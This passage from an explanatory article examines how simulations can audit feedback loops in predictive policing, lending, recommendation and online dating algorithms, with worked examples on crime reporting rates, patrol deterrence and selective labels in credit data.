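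Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on pairs of Oakland areas, using survey-based estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. In one pair, the area with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7% of the patrols. When the urn was updated only from detected crimes, that area's share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days, but with the correction it settled near 56.7%. In both cases, each ball had a 1% chance of being removed each day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory.

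The same filter works on PredPol without changing its code, because it acts on the records before PredPol reads them. Across 300 simulated years, the allocations from ordinary PredPol varied widely and did not settle at the correct share. With the filter, they fluctuated around that share but were still very noisy.

To use the filter, a department must know how likely its officers were to visit each area, which is difficult if they often ignore the forecast, as they seem to have done in Plainfield. If officers patrol only the top-ranked places, no weighting can recover the crimes elsewhere that nobody had a chance to find, so this kind of correction needs at least a few patrols in every area.

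*Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (2018) presents another algorithm that provably overcomes the loop when it learns from arrests made under its own allocations. Its fairness condition requires that someone who commits a crime face the same chance of arrest in every district.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs cover one officer and two areas, with constant crime rates that patrols don't affect. The officer chooses an area at random, in proportion to the number of records for each area, and records never expire. Ensign and colleagues expect the same problem with more areas. They had no proof for the version in which old records expire, so they relied on simulation.

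Ensign and colleagues also assume that officers find crime, and residents report it, at rates that match the true crime rate. This favours the algorithm, which makes the runaway result more striking. But it also favours their correction, which they acknowledge might fail without this assumption. If officers search people more aggressively in A than in B, the correction adjusts for the number of visits but not for what happens during them, so A will still appear to have more crime.

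### Data, model or too few officers

Lum and Isaac blamed the biased loop on police records. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, argued that the choice of model can create such a loop by itself. They wanted to see what PredPol would do where crimes did not trigger others nearby.

The simulation scattered crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 cells, so no cell was really more dangerous than another. Without patrols, each crime had a 30% chance of being recorded. A high PredPol forecast raised that chance, to represent the extra officers it would attract. The loop was visible by day 10, and by day 48 the cells had separated into heavily policed and barely policed groups.

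Semsar and colleagues object that the experiment doesn't isolate the model's effect. They say only the ten top-ranked areas received police, so hot spots would have appeared even if PredPol had ranked every area the same. The shortage of officers might then have caused the concentration.

Chapman and colleagues don't mention a limit of ten when they describe their method. In their description, the extra recording rose gradually with the forecast, from nothing in cells at least two standard deviations below the average to the maximum in cells at least two above it. This scale, which is not part of PredPol, creates a similar problem. It depends on how a cell compares with the others, so it turns even small, random differences between forecasts into large differences in policing, with the maximum increase in the highest cells and none in the lowest.

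Another test by Chapman and colleagues counts against blaming the model. When they removed the police recording but kept PredPol, the model correctly treated the random crime as background and formed no hot spots. They concluded that the reinforcement came from police dispatch informed by PredPol, which is a weaker claim than that the model creates the bias on its own. Semsar and colleagues correctly object that this test changed the data and not the model. A better design would have replaced PredPol with a simpler forecast and kept everything else fixed.

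The urn model comes close to that experiment. Its forecast is a plain count, with no contagion between crimes, and it can start from equal records in two areas with equal crime. Patrols still become lopsided, so the imbalance requires neither biased initial data nor an earthquake formula. It does require a shortage of officers, because an officer in each area every day would record crime in both at its true rate. But a shortage alone doesn't cause it, since a single officer who chooses an area by a fair coin toss each morning would also learn the true rates.

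Patrols concentrate because officers are scarce and a rule sends them where they found crime before. The starting records influence which neighbourhood gets the patrols, and the prediction rule affects how fast they concentrate. The most direct remedies are to change how the algorithm allocates officers or how it counts what they find.

The strength of the loop also depends on how much crime enters the records without a patrol. In Chapman and colleagues' runs, the cells did not separate when this baseline was high and police added little to it. Similarly, better detection outside the hot spots strongly reduced long-term unfairness in the policing simulation by She and colleagues. Chapman and colleagues saw less reinforcement with sparse crime data resembling those of the English county of Kent, but the recorded crimes also bore little relation to the true ones, so a weak loop doesn't mean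 that the forecasts are good.

### The same loop in lending and elsewhere

D'Amour and colleagues built early simulations of similar loops in 2020, including one of bank lending and one of an inspector dividing attention among several sites. Srinivasan, one of the designers, reports that in the lending simulation, equal approval rates at every step need not produce equal rates over the whole run.

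Suppose a bank approves 90% of creditworthy applicants from each of two groups in its first year and 50% from each in its second. One group has 100 such applicants in the first year and 20 in the second, and the other has 20 and then 100. Over the two years, the bank approves 83% of the first group's creditworthy applicants and 57% of the second's. An auditor who checked each year separately would find no disparity.

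In the attention simulation, the decisions change the true events as well as the records. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, give its equations. Incidents at each site occur at random around an average rate *R*, and each unit of attention can discover one of them. If a site receives *a* units, its rate changes by the next step to

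*R* + *d* if *a* = 0, and *R* − *da* otherwise.

In tests by D'Amour and colleagues, a greedy rule, which places each unit where it is most likely to discover an incident, discovered the most incidents and was also the fairest rule they tried. Yu and colleagues tested the rule with six units of attention and *d* = 0.1. It worked with five sites, but with ten the average incident rate rose sharply.

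This happened because the greedy rule tended to concentrate its units on one site at a time. With five sites, putting six units on one site lowers its rate by 0.6 while the other four rise by 0.1 each, so the total falls by 0.2. With ten sites, the other nine rise by 0.1 each, so the total grows by 0.3. Spreading the six units over six of the ten sites would have lowered the total by 0.2. The same rule can therefore succeed with five sites and fail with ten, which is a good reason to test a policing algorithm with the city's real number of neighbourhoods and officers.

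Yu and colleagues measured fairness as the largest gap between any two sites in the share of incidents discovered. The greedy rule still scored better on this measure than two of their learned policies while incidents were out of control, because the share it discovered was similarly low at every site.

These simulations have only one decision-maker. *MAFE* (Lazri, Nakra and colleagues, 2025) simulates several at once, such as an insurer that sets premiums, a hospital that allocates beds and a planner that funds hospitals and insurance subsidies. A patient may get insurance and still find no hospital bed, so an audit of the insurer or the hospital alone could miss the harm.

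Chance can strongly affect which items become popular in a recommendation system. *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* (Burghardt and Lerman, 2021) simulated 4,000 users and 200 items. The algorithm started with a random 0.1% of the possible choices, then repeatedly recommended one item to each user and retrained on what the users chose. When it always recommended the item it predicted each user would like most, the same item could become very popular in one run and unpopular in another, even though users' preferences were the same in both. The difference came from the random starting sample and the choices that followed. The simulated users were highly simplified, as they were all equally active and their tastes never changed.

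Popularity became more consistent between runs when the algorithm sometimes recommended an item at random. Users also chose more items overall, because the random recommendations produced data on items the algorithm would otherwise not have recommended. Occasional random patrols could likewise give a police department data on neighbourhoods it would otherwise overlook, and would give every neighbourhood the non-zero chance of a visit that Ensign and colleagues' correction requires.

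Unstable loops can also mislead an auditor who averages over runs. If half the runs send 90% of patrols to A and half send 90% to B, the average is an even split that occurred in none of them. A real city gets only one run, so the auditor should measure the disparity within each run before averaging, and report how widely the runs differ.

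## Assumptions about which events are reported and recorded

Suppose one district has 100 burglaries a month and its residents report 40% of them, while another has 200 and its residents report 20%. The police receive 40 reports from each. If officers find no burglaries themselves, the two districts have identical records, and no statistical method can determine from those records which has more crime. More generally, *N* crimes reported at a rate *r* produce *N* × *r* reports, and every pair of values with the same product fits the records equally well.

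Statisticians call this an identification problem. A longer record doesn't help, because ten years of data would contain 4,800 reports from each district. A simulation would still produce different results for the two districts, because patrols could find up to 60 unreported crimes a month in the first and 160 in the second. The modeller has to get the reporting rate from another source or assume it.

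*Surveying Residential Burglaries* (2012) points out that police figures are typically the only crime data collected systematically at the local level, and that changes in reporting make them ambiguous. A fall from 40 reports to 30 could mean that there were fewer burglaries or that fewer victims called the police. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares an area's records with those of similar areas to find unusual patterns. These patterns can show an auditor where to look, but the paper acknowledges that they don't measure how much crime is missing from the records.

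### The share of crimes that enter the records

A crime stays out of the records only if nobody reports it and every officer in the area misses it. The chance that nobody reports it is 1 − *r*, and the chance that *k* officers all miss it is, as before, (1 − *p*)^*k*. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the crime goes unrecorded, so

recorded share = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.5, the formula gives these shares:

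| Reporting rate | No officers | One officer | Two officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The multiplication assumes that officers are equally likely to find crimes that residents report and crimes they don't. This is doubtful because a fight outside a bar may be both reported by phone and seen by a passing officer, while an assault at home may be neither. With a reporting rate of 0.4 and one officer, the recorded share is 70% under independence. It would be 50% if the crimes the officer found included every reported one, and 90% if the officer found only unreported crimes.

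The formula also counts each crime once, but Semsar and colleagues describe appending the reported crimes to the detected ones. A program that does this without removing duplicates would create 115 records for every 100 crimes in an area with two officers. The area would then appear to have 2.9 times as much crime as an otherwise identical area with no officers, rather than 2.1 times as much with duplicates removed.

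Victims or witnesses make about 80% of crime reports and police at the scene make about 6%, according to figures cited in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* (Wu and Frias-Martinez, 2024). With one officer per area and the values above, police alone would supply 30 of every 70 recorded crimes, or 43%. That share would fall to 6% only if officers detected about 4% of crimes. A detection rate of 0.5 therefore greatly overstates the share of records that come from patrols, at least for crimes that have victims.

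The table also shows why reporting weakens the feedback loop without removing it. If nobody reports crime, an area with two officers records 75 of its 100 crimes, and an identical area with no officers records none. At a reporting rate of 0.4 the figures are 85 and 40, and at 0.8 they are 95 and 80. The gap disappears only if residents report every crime. When Ensign and colleagues ran PredPol itself on a mixture of reported and detected crimes, it still seemed prone to runaway feedback, even when the data included many reports.

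The formula solves the identification problem only if patrols change neither the amount of crime nor residents' willingness to report it, and officers can find every kind of crime. Suppose a district records 40, 70 and 85 crimes a month with zero, one and two officers. The gain halves from 30 to 15, so under these assumptions each officer finds half of the crimes still unrecorded, and the true total is 100. But patrols rarely come across fraud or domestic violence, so a real series would level off below the true total.

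### When reporting rates differ between areas

Suppose two areas have 100 crimes each, and residents report 40% of them in A and 20% in B. Without patrols, 40 crimes would be recorded in A and 20 in B. One officer in each area, again with *p* = 0.5, would raise the counts to 70 and 60, narrowing the gap because B has more unreported crime to find. But an algorithm that sends both officers to the area with more recorded crime would choose A, leaving B with no patrols and changing the counts to 85 and 20.

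Leaving detected crimes out of the data would stop the feedback loop but not correct this error. If the officer in Ensign and colleagues' urn model learned only from reports, A would receive two-thirds of the visits indefinitely. Their correction for unequal visits wouldn't fix the error either, because it adjusts only the detected crimes.

PredPol and the makers of HunchLab, another forecasting system, have defended their products by saying that the systems don't rely on arrests. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested what happens when a forecast uses only victims' reports.

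The simulation is set in Bogotá, Colombia, because crime reporting rates are available for its districts. The city's chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 randomly chosen residents twice a year, asking whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18% across the 19 urban districts, and the share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33%.

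Akpinar and colleagues used a self-exciting process, the kind of model behind PredPol, to generate possible crimes across a map of the city for 2,190 simulated days. In each district, they randomly selected enough of these to match the district's population and victimisation rate, and treated them as the true crimes. They divided all populations by 40 to save computing time. They then marked each true crime as reported with a probability equal to the district's reporting rate. By the survey's figures, the district of Kennedy has about 1.6 times as many true crimes as the district of Usaquén, but 3.4 times as many reported ones.

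Akpinar and colleagues tested a self-exciting model and a simple moving average, which forecasts crime in each one-kilometre square from that square's recent crime counts. They trained each model on about four years of data, then made daily forecasts for 189 days, adding each day's new crimes to the data before the next forecast. The 50 squares with the highest forecasts, about 5.7% of the city, became that day's hot spots. They repeated the experiment 50 times with new synthetic crimes.

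When the self-exciting model was trained on all true crimes, it gave every district about the right number of hot spots. When it was trained only on reported crimes, Usaquén, where 13% of victims report, received on average 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% report, received 126.1%, or about 3.3 squares too many each day. Akpinar and colleagues also found that the lowest true crime rate at which a square became a hot spot averaged 0.73 crimes a day in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims report, compared with 0.27 in Kennedy. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe therefore needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to attract police attention.

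The moving average produced similar errors, which suggests that the errors came from the data and not from PredPol's theory of crime. But the two models are not fully independent, because both forecast from a weighted average of recent nearby crimes.

Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but often selected the wrong squares. Suppose two squares in Usaquén each have ten crimes, and by chance residents report three in one square and none in the other. Dividing by the district's rate of 0.13 gives estimates of 23 and 0. The correction multiplies the number of reported crimes, so it can't restore crimes in a square with no reports. To fix this, the city would need a reporting rate for every square, which would require separate surveys in hundreds of small areas.

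Akpinar and colleagues tested the forecasts under favourable conditions, since the self-exciting model had almost the same form as the process that generated the crimes. The survey's reporting rates are less reliable. If the chamber spread its interviews evenly across districts, Usaquén had about 526 respondents, of whom about 95 were victims. A reporting rate of 13% among 95 people has a margin of error of around 7 percentage points. The districts with the highest and lowest rates probably differ, but many of those in between may not. The survey also recorded where victims lived, whereas the simulation applied the rates to crimes committed in each district.

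Most importantly for an audit, patrols did not affect the data. The simulation did not include officers visiting hot spots and finding or deterring crime there, and reporting rates stayed fixed. The Bogotá figures therefore measure only the error from unequal reporting. In a full simulation, patrols could reduce that error by finding unreported crime in Usaquén, but only if the algorithm sent some there.

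### Crimes that officers downgrade or add

Police may reject a report or record the crime incorrectly. Wu and Frias-Martinez separate a resident's decision to report from the police's decision to record. In their example from Kensington, police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to report. They combine the two steps into one rate because police forces rarely release the information needed to separate them. A simulation can model the steps separately by giving each report a probability *c* of being recorded correctly and replacing *r* with *r* × *c* in the formula. If residents report 40% of crimes and officers downgrade a tenth of those, the effective rate is 36%, although a victim survey would still show 40%.

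Brantingham's *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* describes how officers' prejudice could make records understate or overstate crimes. An officer prejudiced against a burglary victim might record the burglary as vandalism or discourage the victim from filing a report. The same officer, on catching a suspect, might record a trespass as a burglary. Police learn of most property crimes from the public, so Brantingham expects downgrading to be much more common. Prejudice would then mostly lead to too little policing of the affected group. He presents this as a hypothesis and has no count of either practice.

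He then simulated how such changes would affect a PredPol-style forecast. He generated 620 crimes at one location from a process with known settings, removed between 2% and 20% of them at random, and fitted the model again, five times for each percentage. The estimated background rate fell steadily as he removed more crimes. However, until he had removed about 20%, most average estimates stayed within the range of ordinary variation, which he measured from five runs with no bias. Adding crimes had a noticeable effect sooner, once the added crimes exceeded about 5% of the total. The estimated background rate rose, but the estimated tendency of one crime to trigger others fell, because crimes added at random times blurred the clusters.

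Smaller biases may still be harmful. Ordinary variation raises the forecast in some neighbourhoods and lowers it in others, so much of it averages out. But if officers downgrade 10% of burglaries in every Black neighbourhood, all those forecasts are too low, even though no single record looks odd. Small changes can also matter where a department patrols only its top-ranked locations. Brantingham notes that a slight bias could move a location from 21st place to 20th and so put it on the patrol list.

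His simulation had no patrols, so a biased record could not influence where officers went next. It also changed crimes uniformly at random, and he accepts that the results might be quite different if officers mostly altered crimes that came in clusters. An audit can address both limitations by simulating the whole feedback loop between records and patrols and letting *c* vary between neighbourhoods.

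### Four ways to set the reporting rate

The simplest option is to use one reporting rate for all crimes, such as the 0.4 that Semsar and colleagues use for Baltimore. A national victim survey can supply this rate, and it is enough to show that patrols alone can distort the records. But a single rate can't reproduce the Bogotá error, because it assumes that reporting is the same in every neighbourhood. If an audit that uses one rate finds that an algorithm treats two neighbourhoods alike, that result may be due to this assumption.

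Using a separate reporting rate for each crime type is a clear improvement and takes little effort. In the US National Crime Victimization Survey for 2018, cited by Akpinar and colleagues, victims reported 63% of robberies, 61% of aggravated assaults, 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. With these rates, the share of crime reported in an area depends on the kinds of crime it has. An area with 80 robberies and 20 simple assaults would produce about 58 reports, and one with 20 robberies and 80 simple assaults about 43, although each has 100 crimes.

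Household surveys can't supply a rate for every type of crime. They miss shoplifting, where the victim is a business, and drug possession, which has no victim to interview. For drug crime, an auditor needs another source, such as the drug-use survey used in the Oakland simulation. Such a survey records where users live, not where they buy or carry drugs. To this objection, HRDAG responds that about 65% of the Oakland incidents involved possession rather than dealing, and that dealing is less likely to happen near home. In Oakland, residence is therefore a reasonable approximation of where the crime happened, but it would be a poor one in an audit of dealing.

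The Bogotá results are a strong argument for letting reporting rates vary by area, but few cities have the data. The US survey covers around 95,000 households, yet its finest published geographic breakdown is urban, suburban and rural areas. Wu and Frias-Martinez instead infer local reporting rates from census figures such as poverty, unemployment and the share of households headed by women. They built these estimates into a neural network that forecasts crime in Baltimore, Minneapolis, Austin and Chicago. Its forecasts were fairer but less accurate than those of the models they compared it with. The loss of accuracy is hard to interpret because no city has a complete record of the crimes that occurred to check the forecasts against.

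Inferring reporting rates from poverty is also risky. Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, had the city's lowest reporting rate, and the survey showed no clear link between a district's wealth and its reporting rate. US evidence is mixed. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites one study in which residents of poorer neighbourhoods were less willing to report crime, and a later analysis that found this only among men. Brantingham cites national figures in which white victims report less often than Black or Latino victims. An auditor who assumes that poor or Black neighbourhoods report less could therefore introduce an error that the real data don't have.

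The most ambitious option is to let reporting change with trust in the police, as there is good reason to think it does. Akpinar and colleagues cite research by Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk in Milwaukee, where residents, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, became far less likely to report crime after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. They also cite Lee Ann Slocum's finding that people the police have approached are less likely to report later crimes, especially if they are African American or poor. Patrols that involve many stops could therefore reduce reports from a neighbourhood while adding detected crimes to its record.

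*A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) includes crime reporting in a model of Bolivia. The chance that a simulated victim reports a crime depends on trust in institutions, how fairly the police behave and witness protection. Trust changes with the victim's experience. In a 2025 household survey, 13.65% of respondents had been victims in the previous year, and 16.91% of those victims had made a formal report. Average trust in the police was 0.470 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's reporting rule produced too many reports at first, so calibration lowered it by 0.162.

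One set of simulated reforms, which combined fairer procedures, oversight and witness protection, raised trust by 19.1% and left the number of victims essentially unchanged. After a reform like this, a higher reporting rate can raise recorded crime even if true crime stays the same or falls. For example, if 1,000 crimes with a reporting rate of 17% become 950 crimes with a rate of 20%, reports increase from 170 to 190, and an algorithm that uses only the records would send more patrols.

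The survey cannot show how strongly reporting responds to trust, because it gives only the average of each at one time. A model in which trust has no effect can match both averages as well as one in which it has a large effect. If trust rose from 0.47 to 0.57, reporting might stay at 17% or rise to 22%, and the 2025 figures are consistent with either. Repeated surveys of the same people would help, preferably before and after a change in policing. Other audits should follow Fernández Salguero in labelling each input as a survey figure, outside evidence or an assumption. Here the labels make it easy to see that the response to trust doesn't come from Bolivian data.

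Most cities can sensibly start with reporting rates by crime type, then vary them between areas over a range like Bogotá's. If the preferred patrol system changes within that range, the city needs a local survey before it can rely on the audit. The survey should ask where the crime happened as well as where the victim lives. It is worth making reporting depend on trust in the police when the patrols under test would greatly change how often residents meet officers, but without repeated surveys the strength of that effect is a guess.

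### Loans that nobody made

Lenders face a similar problem, because they learn whether someone repays only if they approve the loan. Researchers call these outcomes selective labels. In 2012 the US lending platform LendingClub received 390,644 applications that *Hidden Tails* (2026) could analyze, and it issued 53,367 loans. It required a credit score of at least 660, and none of the 180,903 applicants known to be below that score received a loan, so the records contain no evidence about whether they would have repaid.

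Statistical methods called reject inference try to fill this gap by estimating whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines one such attempt at a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and 169 of those accepted defaulted. Without further assumptions, the default rate among all applicants could be from 1.7%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 61%, if none would have. The paper concludes that the bank's data do not identify the quantity that the method is supposed to correct.

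Retraining a model only on the cases it accepted can make it worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which a model accepts only applicants of one type, all of whom turn out well. When the decision-maker refits the model to these cases, its single parameter goes to the highest value allowed. The rejected applicants' outcomes might have shown that this was a mistake, but they never enter the data.

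Fairness measures can fail completely when a lender learns who was creditworthy only among the people it approved. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, consider equality of opportunity, which requires a lender to approve the same share of creditworthy people in each group. Suppose a bank approves 90 of 100 creditworthy applicants in one group and 30 of 100 in another. The true gap is 60 percentage points. But the bank's records identify only the 90 and the 30 as creditworthy, so its measured approval rate is 100% in both groups. The measured gap is therefore zero, and would be zero whichever applicants the bank approved.

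In their simulation, applicants have credit scores from 1 to 10, which rise by one when they repay a loan and fall by one when they default. A lending algorithm that did not account for fairness had an average gap of 0.38. Three algorithms designed to limit the gap, but which measured it only among approved applicants, had gaps between 0.30 and 0.41. One that was given every applicant's true outcome had a gap of 0.05.

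Valdrighi and colleagues' own method reached 0.03 without that information. It predicts the missing outcomes, giving more weight to the approved applicants who most resemble the rejected ones, and it encourages the lender to approve some uncertain cases. Their lender made less money, however, turning 1,000 units into 1,246, while the four lenders with large gaps finished with about 1,625 to 1,630. The method's guarantee requires that every kind of applicant the lender rejects has had some chance of approval. The method still worked in the simulation under a mild breach of this condition, but LendingClub's fixed minimum score breaches it much more seriously.

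A simulation audit of a lender can calculate both the true gap and the gap that the lender would see, because the program determines whether each rejected applicant would have repaid. Those repayment rates are assumptions, like the reporting rates in a patrol model. A bank can measure them by lending to a random sample of applicants it would normally reject and seeing who repays, but police have no equivalent method for unreported burglaries.

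## Assumptions about how people respond to the algorithm

A simulation can use accurate reporting rates and still mislead if nobody in it reacts to the algorithm. Offenders may give up or move a few streets away when they see more police, and officers may look harder for crime where it is forecast. Applicants rejected by a bank may stop applying, and platform users may come to prefer whatever they are shown. Each of these responses can reverse an audit's conclusion, and evidence about most of them is limited.

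### Two areas with offenders who react

In a hypothetical example, two areas, A and B, would each have 100 crimes a month without police. The department has ten officers and happens to start with seven in A and three in B. Each officer detects 5% of the crimes in their area, so police at first detect 35% of crimes in A and 15% in B. Every month the department divides its officers in proportion to the crimes recorded in each area the previous month.

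The table shows the first month under four assumptions. With deterrence, each officer prevents 5% of the crimes that would have happened in their area. With displacement, those crimes happen in the other area instead. With vigilance, each officer detects 6% of crimes in the area with more officers and 4% in the other, but deters none.

| Response | True crimes in A and B | Detected crimes in A and B | A's next share of officers, no crimes reported | A's next share, 40% reported |
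|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 and 100 | 35 and 15 | 70% | 55% |
| Deterrence | 65 and 85 | 23 and 13 | 64% | 49% |
| Displacement | 80 and 120 | 28 and 18 | 61% | 45% |
| Vigilance | 100 and 100 | 42 and 12 | 78% | 58% |

Deterrence and displacement both weaken the loop, because the extra officers in A leave fewer crimes there to find. For crimes that nobody reports, deterrence brings A's share of officers below 52% within six months, while an auditor who ignored it would predict a permanent 70/30 split. Vigilance pushes A's share above 96% in the same time. If officers are vigilant and also deter crime, A's share settles at 80% when each officer prevents 5% of crimes and at 60% when each prevents 10%, so an auditor needs to know how strong deterrence is.

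Deterrence and displacement have similar effects on the patrols but not on the public. Total crime falls from 200 to 150 with deterrence and stays at 200 with displacement.

The results also depend on the allocation rule. Suppose all ten officers start in A and always go to the area with more recorded crime, while offenders move away from them. A then has 50 crimes and B has 150. If nobody reports these crimes, B's never enter the records and the officers stay in A permanently. If residents report 40%, the records show 35 crimes in A and 60 in B, so all ten officers move to B, and a month later they move back.

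A patrol system can also look less fair because it deters crime. In the first month, the gap in police-to-crime ratio is 0.8 if nobody reacts to the patrols and about 1.09 with deterrence, since the patrols have reduced crime in A. An auditor can avoid this by calculating the ratio with the crime that would have happened without patrols, which a simulation can provide.

A city can't easily tell from its crime records how people are responding to patrols. If residents report 40% of crimes, A would record 40 a month without patrols. With seven officers and deterrence, it would still record about 40, because crime would fall from 100 to 65 but police would detect more of it. Calls from residents would fall from 40 to 26, showing the improvement, as long as residents' trust in the police, and so their willingness to report, stayed the same.

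The Oakland simulation with feedback and the policing simulation by She and colleagues both assumed some vigilance, in that officers find more crime where the forecast is high.

### What crime simulations assume

Many crime simulations take their rules from theories of opportunity. *Agent-Based Modeling in Criminology* (Birks, Groff and Malleson, 2025) describes several models of street robbery that draw on the routine activity approach, which holds that crime happens when a willing offender meets a suitable target and nobody is there to prevent it. Simulated offenders, victims and bystanders travel along realistic street networks, and robberies depend on who meets whom. In one such model, by Groff, people were more likely to become victims when they spent more time away from home, even though the numbers of potential offenders and victims stayed the same.

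The assumption that police presence deters crime has better support than most of the rules in these models. Birks and colleagues cite many field studies, including randomised trials, in which sending police to small, high-crime places reduced crime. Those studies could not show whether hot spot policing would reduce crime across a whole city, so researchers turned to simulation. Weisburd and colleagues used a model to compare no police, random patrols, and hot spot patrols at low and high intensity. The hot spot patrols significantly reduced robbery across the simulated jurisdiction. Wooditch used the same model and found a further reduction when officers spent up to 30% of their unallocated time in hot spots.

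These simulations are useful for working out what deterrence would do across a city. They can't measure how strong it is, because the modeller has to specify how the simulated offenders react to an officer. Birks and colleagues say that modellers might need new data on, for example, the deterrent effect of a prevention measure before building a model.

The evidence about offenders is weaker still. Researchers know about only a small, unrepresentative selection of offenders, so they largely have to guess how motivation varies and where offenders live. Theories often can't make up for the missing data because they are too loosely specified to turn into code. For example, a theory may include the idea that offenders learn about their surroundings without specifying how fast, but the code requires a numerical rate.

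Different rules can produce the same crime hot spots, so a realistic map of simulated crime doesn't prove that the model's rules are right. Birks and colleagues recommend comparing a model with several independent patterns, such as the concentration of crime in a few places and the repeated victimisation of the same people. They also complain that researchers mostly publish new models instead of replicating old ones. An auditor who takes a deterrence rule from a published simulation may therefore be relying on one modeller's guess.

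### Where behavioural rules come from

The simplest assumption is that people's behaviour stays fixed. This needs no behavioural data and isolates the algorithm's own effect, so it makes a good first run. It fails when people's reactions are large enough to matter, as in the two-area example. Rules from social theory allow for reactions, but the modeller has to turn a general claim into exact numbers, often with little to base them on.

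Statistical estimates of how people respond require records of what they chose and what else they could have chosen. Such records exist for transplant centres deciding on organ offers and for families ranking schools. The estimates are less reliable when the new algorithm creates situations that the old data don't contain. If a city has never had more than three officers in a neighbourhood, its records can't show how offenders would react to ten.

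A modeller can instead give agents a goal and let them learn a strategy by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. This requires a precise reward and a simulated world for the agents to practise in. It suits an audit of how much damage a determined person could do, such as a burglar who works out the patrol schedule. But most people don't pursue one goal that consistently, and a learned strategy may exploit a quirk of the simulation with no real-world equivalent.

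Language-model agents need only a written description of a person and a situation, from which the model generates the person's actions. They are the easiest agents to set up, but relying on them is risky because their answers sound plausible whether or not real people would behave that way.

### Lending that changes who applies

*Simulating Eutopia* shows how much results can depend on one assumption about who applies for loans. The simulator contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women. Their starting wealth is based on census income data, which makes the men richer on average. Within each group, the chance of default falls from 25% for the poorest person to 5% for the richest, so men and women are equally risky overall. Repaying a loan adds 17% of its value to the borrower's wealth, while a default or a rejection leaves wealth unchanged.

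A group's rate of applications follows the same kind of self-exciting process as PredPol's crime forecast:

λ(*t*) = *f* + Σ 0.3*e*^(−2(*t* − *tⱼ*)),

where the sum runs over the group's past approvals and *tⱼ* is the time of approval *j*. Each approval encourages more applications for a short while, and a rejection adds nothing. The base rate *f* depends on relative wealth. If *m* is the group's average wealth and *M* is the average for the two groups, *f* is proportional to

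2 × [1 + 2(*m*/*M* − 1)],

with a minimum of 0.5. If men are 10% above the average and women 10% below, the values are 2.4 and 1.6, so men's base rate is 1.5 times women's. At 25% above and below, it is three times as high.

This is enough to make inequality grow even when the lender treats everyone equally. When the lender approved everyone, the gap in average wealth grew from $13,200 to about $3.3 million over 3,000 simulated episodes, and men's wealth grew ten times as fast as women's. The gap still reached about $1.5 million when the lender knew every applicant's true risk and ignored sex. These sums aren't believable as forecasts, since nobody in the simulation ever spends or loses money, but the widening of the gap follows clearly from the rules.

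The researchers also trained lenders by reinforcement learning. A standard learner, which treated the population as fixed, learned to approve nearly everyone under five of six fairness objectives. A second learner accounted for how its decisions would change later applications. With profit as its only aim, it earned 7.5 million, compared with the standard learner's 1.1 million.

When the second lender also had to approve similar shares of creditworthy men and women, it met that requirement early on, and the requirement then stopped affecting its decisions. The wealth gap still reached about $1.09 million, close to the $1.18 million under the lender that maximized only profit. Men filed four times as many applications as women. The share of women who received a loan in a given episode peaked at 5 to 7% and then fell to 1.8%. An audit limited to applicants would have missed this because it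 would have excluded the women who had stopped applying.

Penalising the wealth gap itself worked much better in the main results, where the gap was $46,500 and the profit was 4.9 million, about two-thirds of the maximum. But those results used a fixed penalty, while the other objectives used one that adjusted itself during the run. With a self-adjusting penalty, the average gap was $71,900 and the profit was only 1.3 million, about a sixth of the maximum. The gap had a standard deviation of $298,000 across ten runs, so some runs were far less equal than the average.

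*Simulating Eutopia* uses response settings that the researchers chose rather than estimated from real applicants. An auditor should try several strengths for the wealth effect, including zero, which would give men and women the same base rate however unequal their wealth became. The assumption that defaults don't harm borrowers matters just as much. Unlike in the Google lending simulation, a loan can never hurt the borrower, so generous lending is bound to look better.

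### A dating site that changes preferences

Dating platforms often let users filter potential partners by race. Hutson and colleagues suggested that removing these filters, among other design changes, could increase interracial relationships. Anderson and colleagues doubted that more opportunities to meet would be enough, given people's existing preferences. *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms* (Ionescu, Hannák and Joseph, 2021) uses simulation to examine this disagreement.

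The simulated dating platform starts with 300 users and gains four a day for 2,000 days. Each user belongs to one of two races, has several other traits, and weights each trait by how much it matters in a partner. Users normally filter their searches by the trait with the largest weight. They exchange messages, start relationships, and leave when they find a long-term partner or run out of patience.

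The weights change with experience. A good interaction with someone of the same race strengthens the preference for same-race partners, and a bad one weakens it. Preferences also move towards a social norm:

new weight = (1 − *s*) × old weight + *s* × norm.

The norm is roughly the average preference on the site while users are there, and the norms of the wider society apply once a couple meets offline. Ionescu and colleagues tried values of 0, 1% and 5% for *s*. If the norm ignored race entirely, a user's weight on race would halve in about two weeks at 5% and about ten weeks at 1%.

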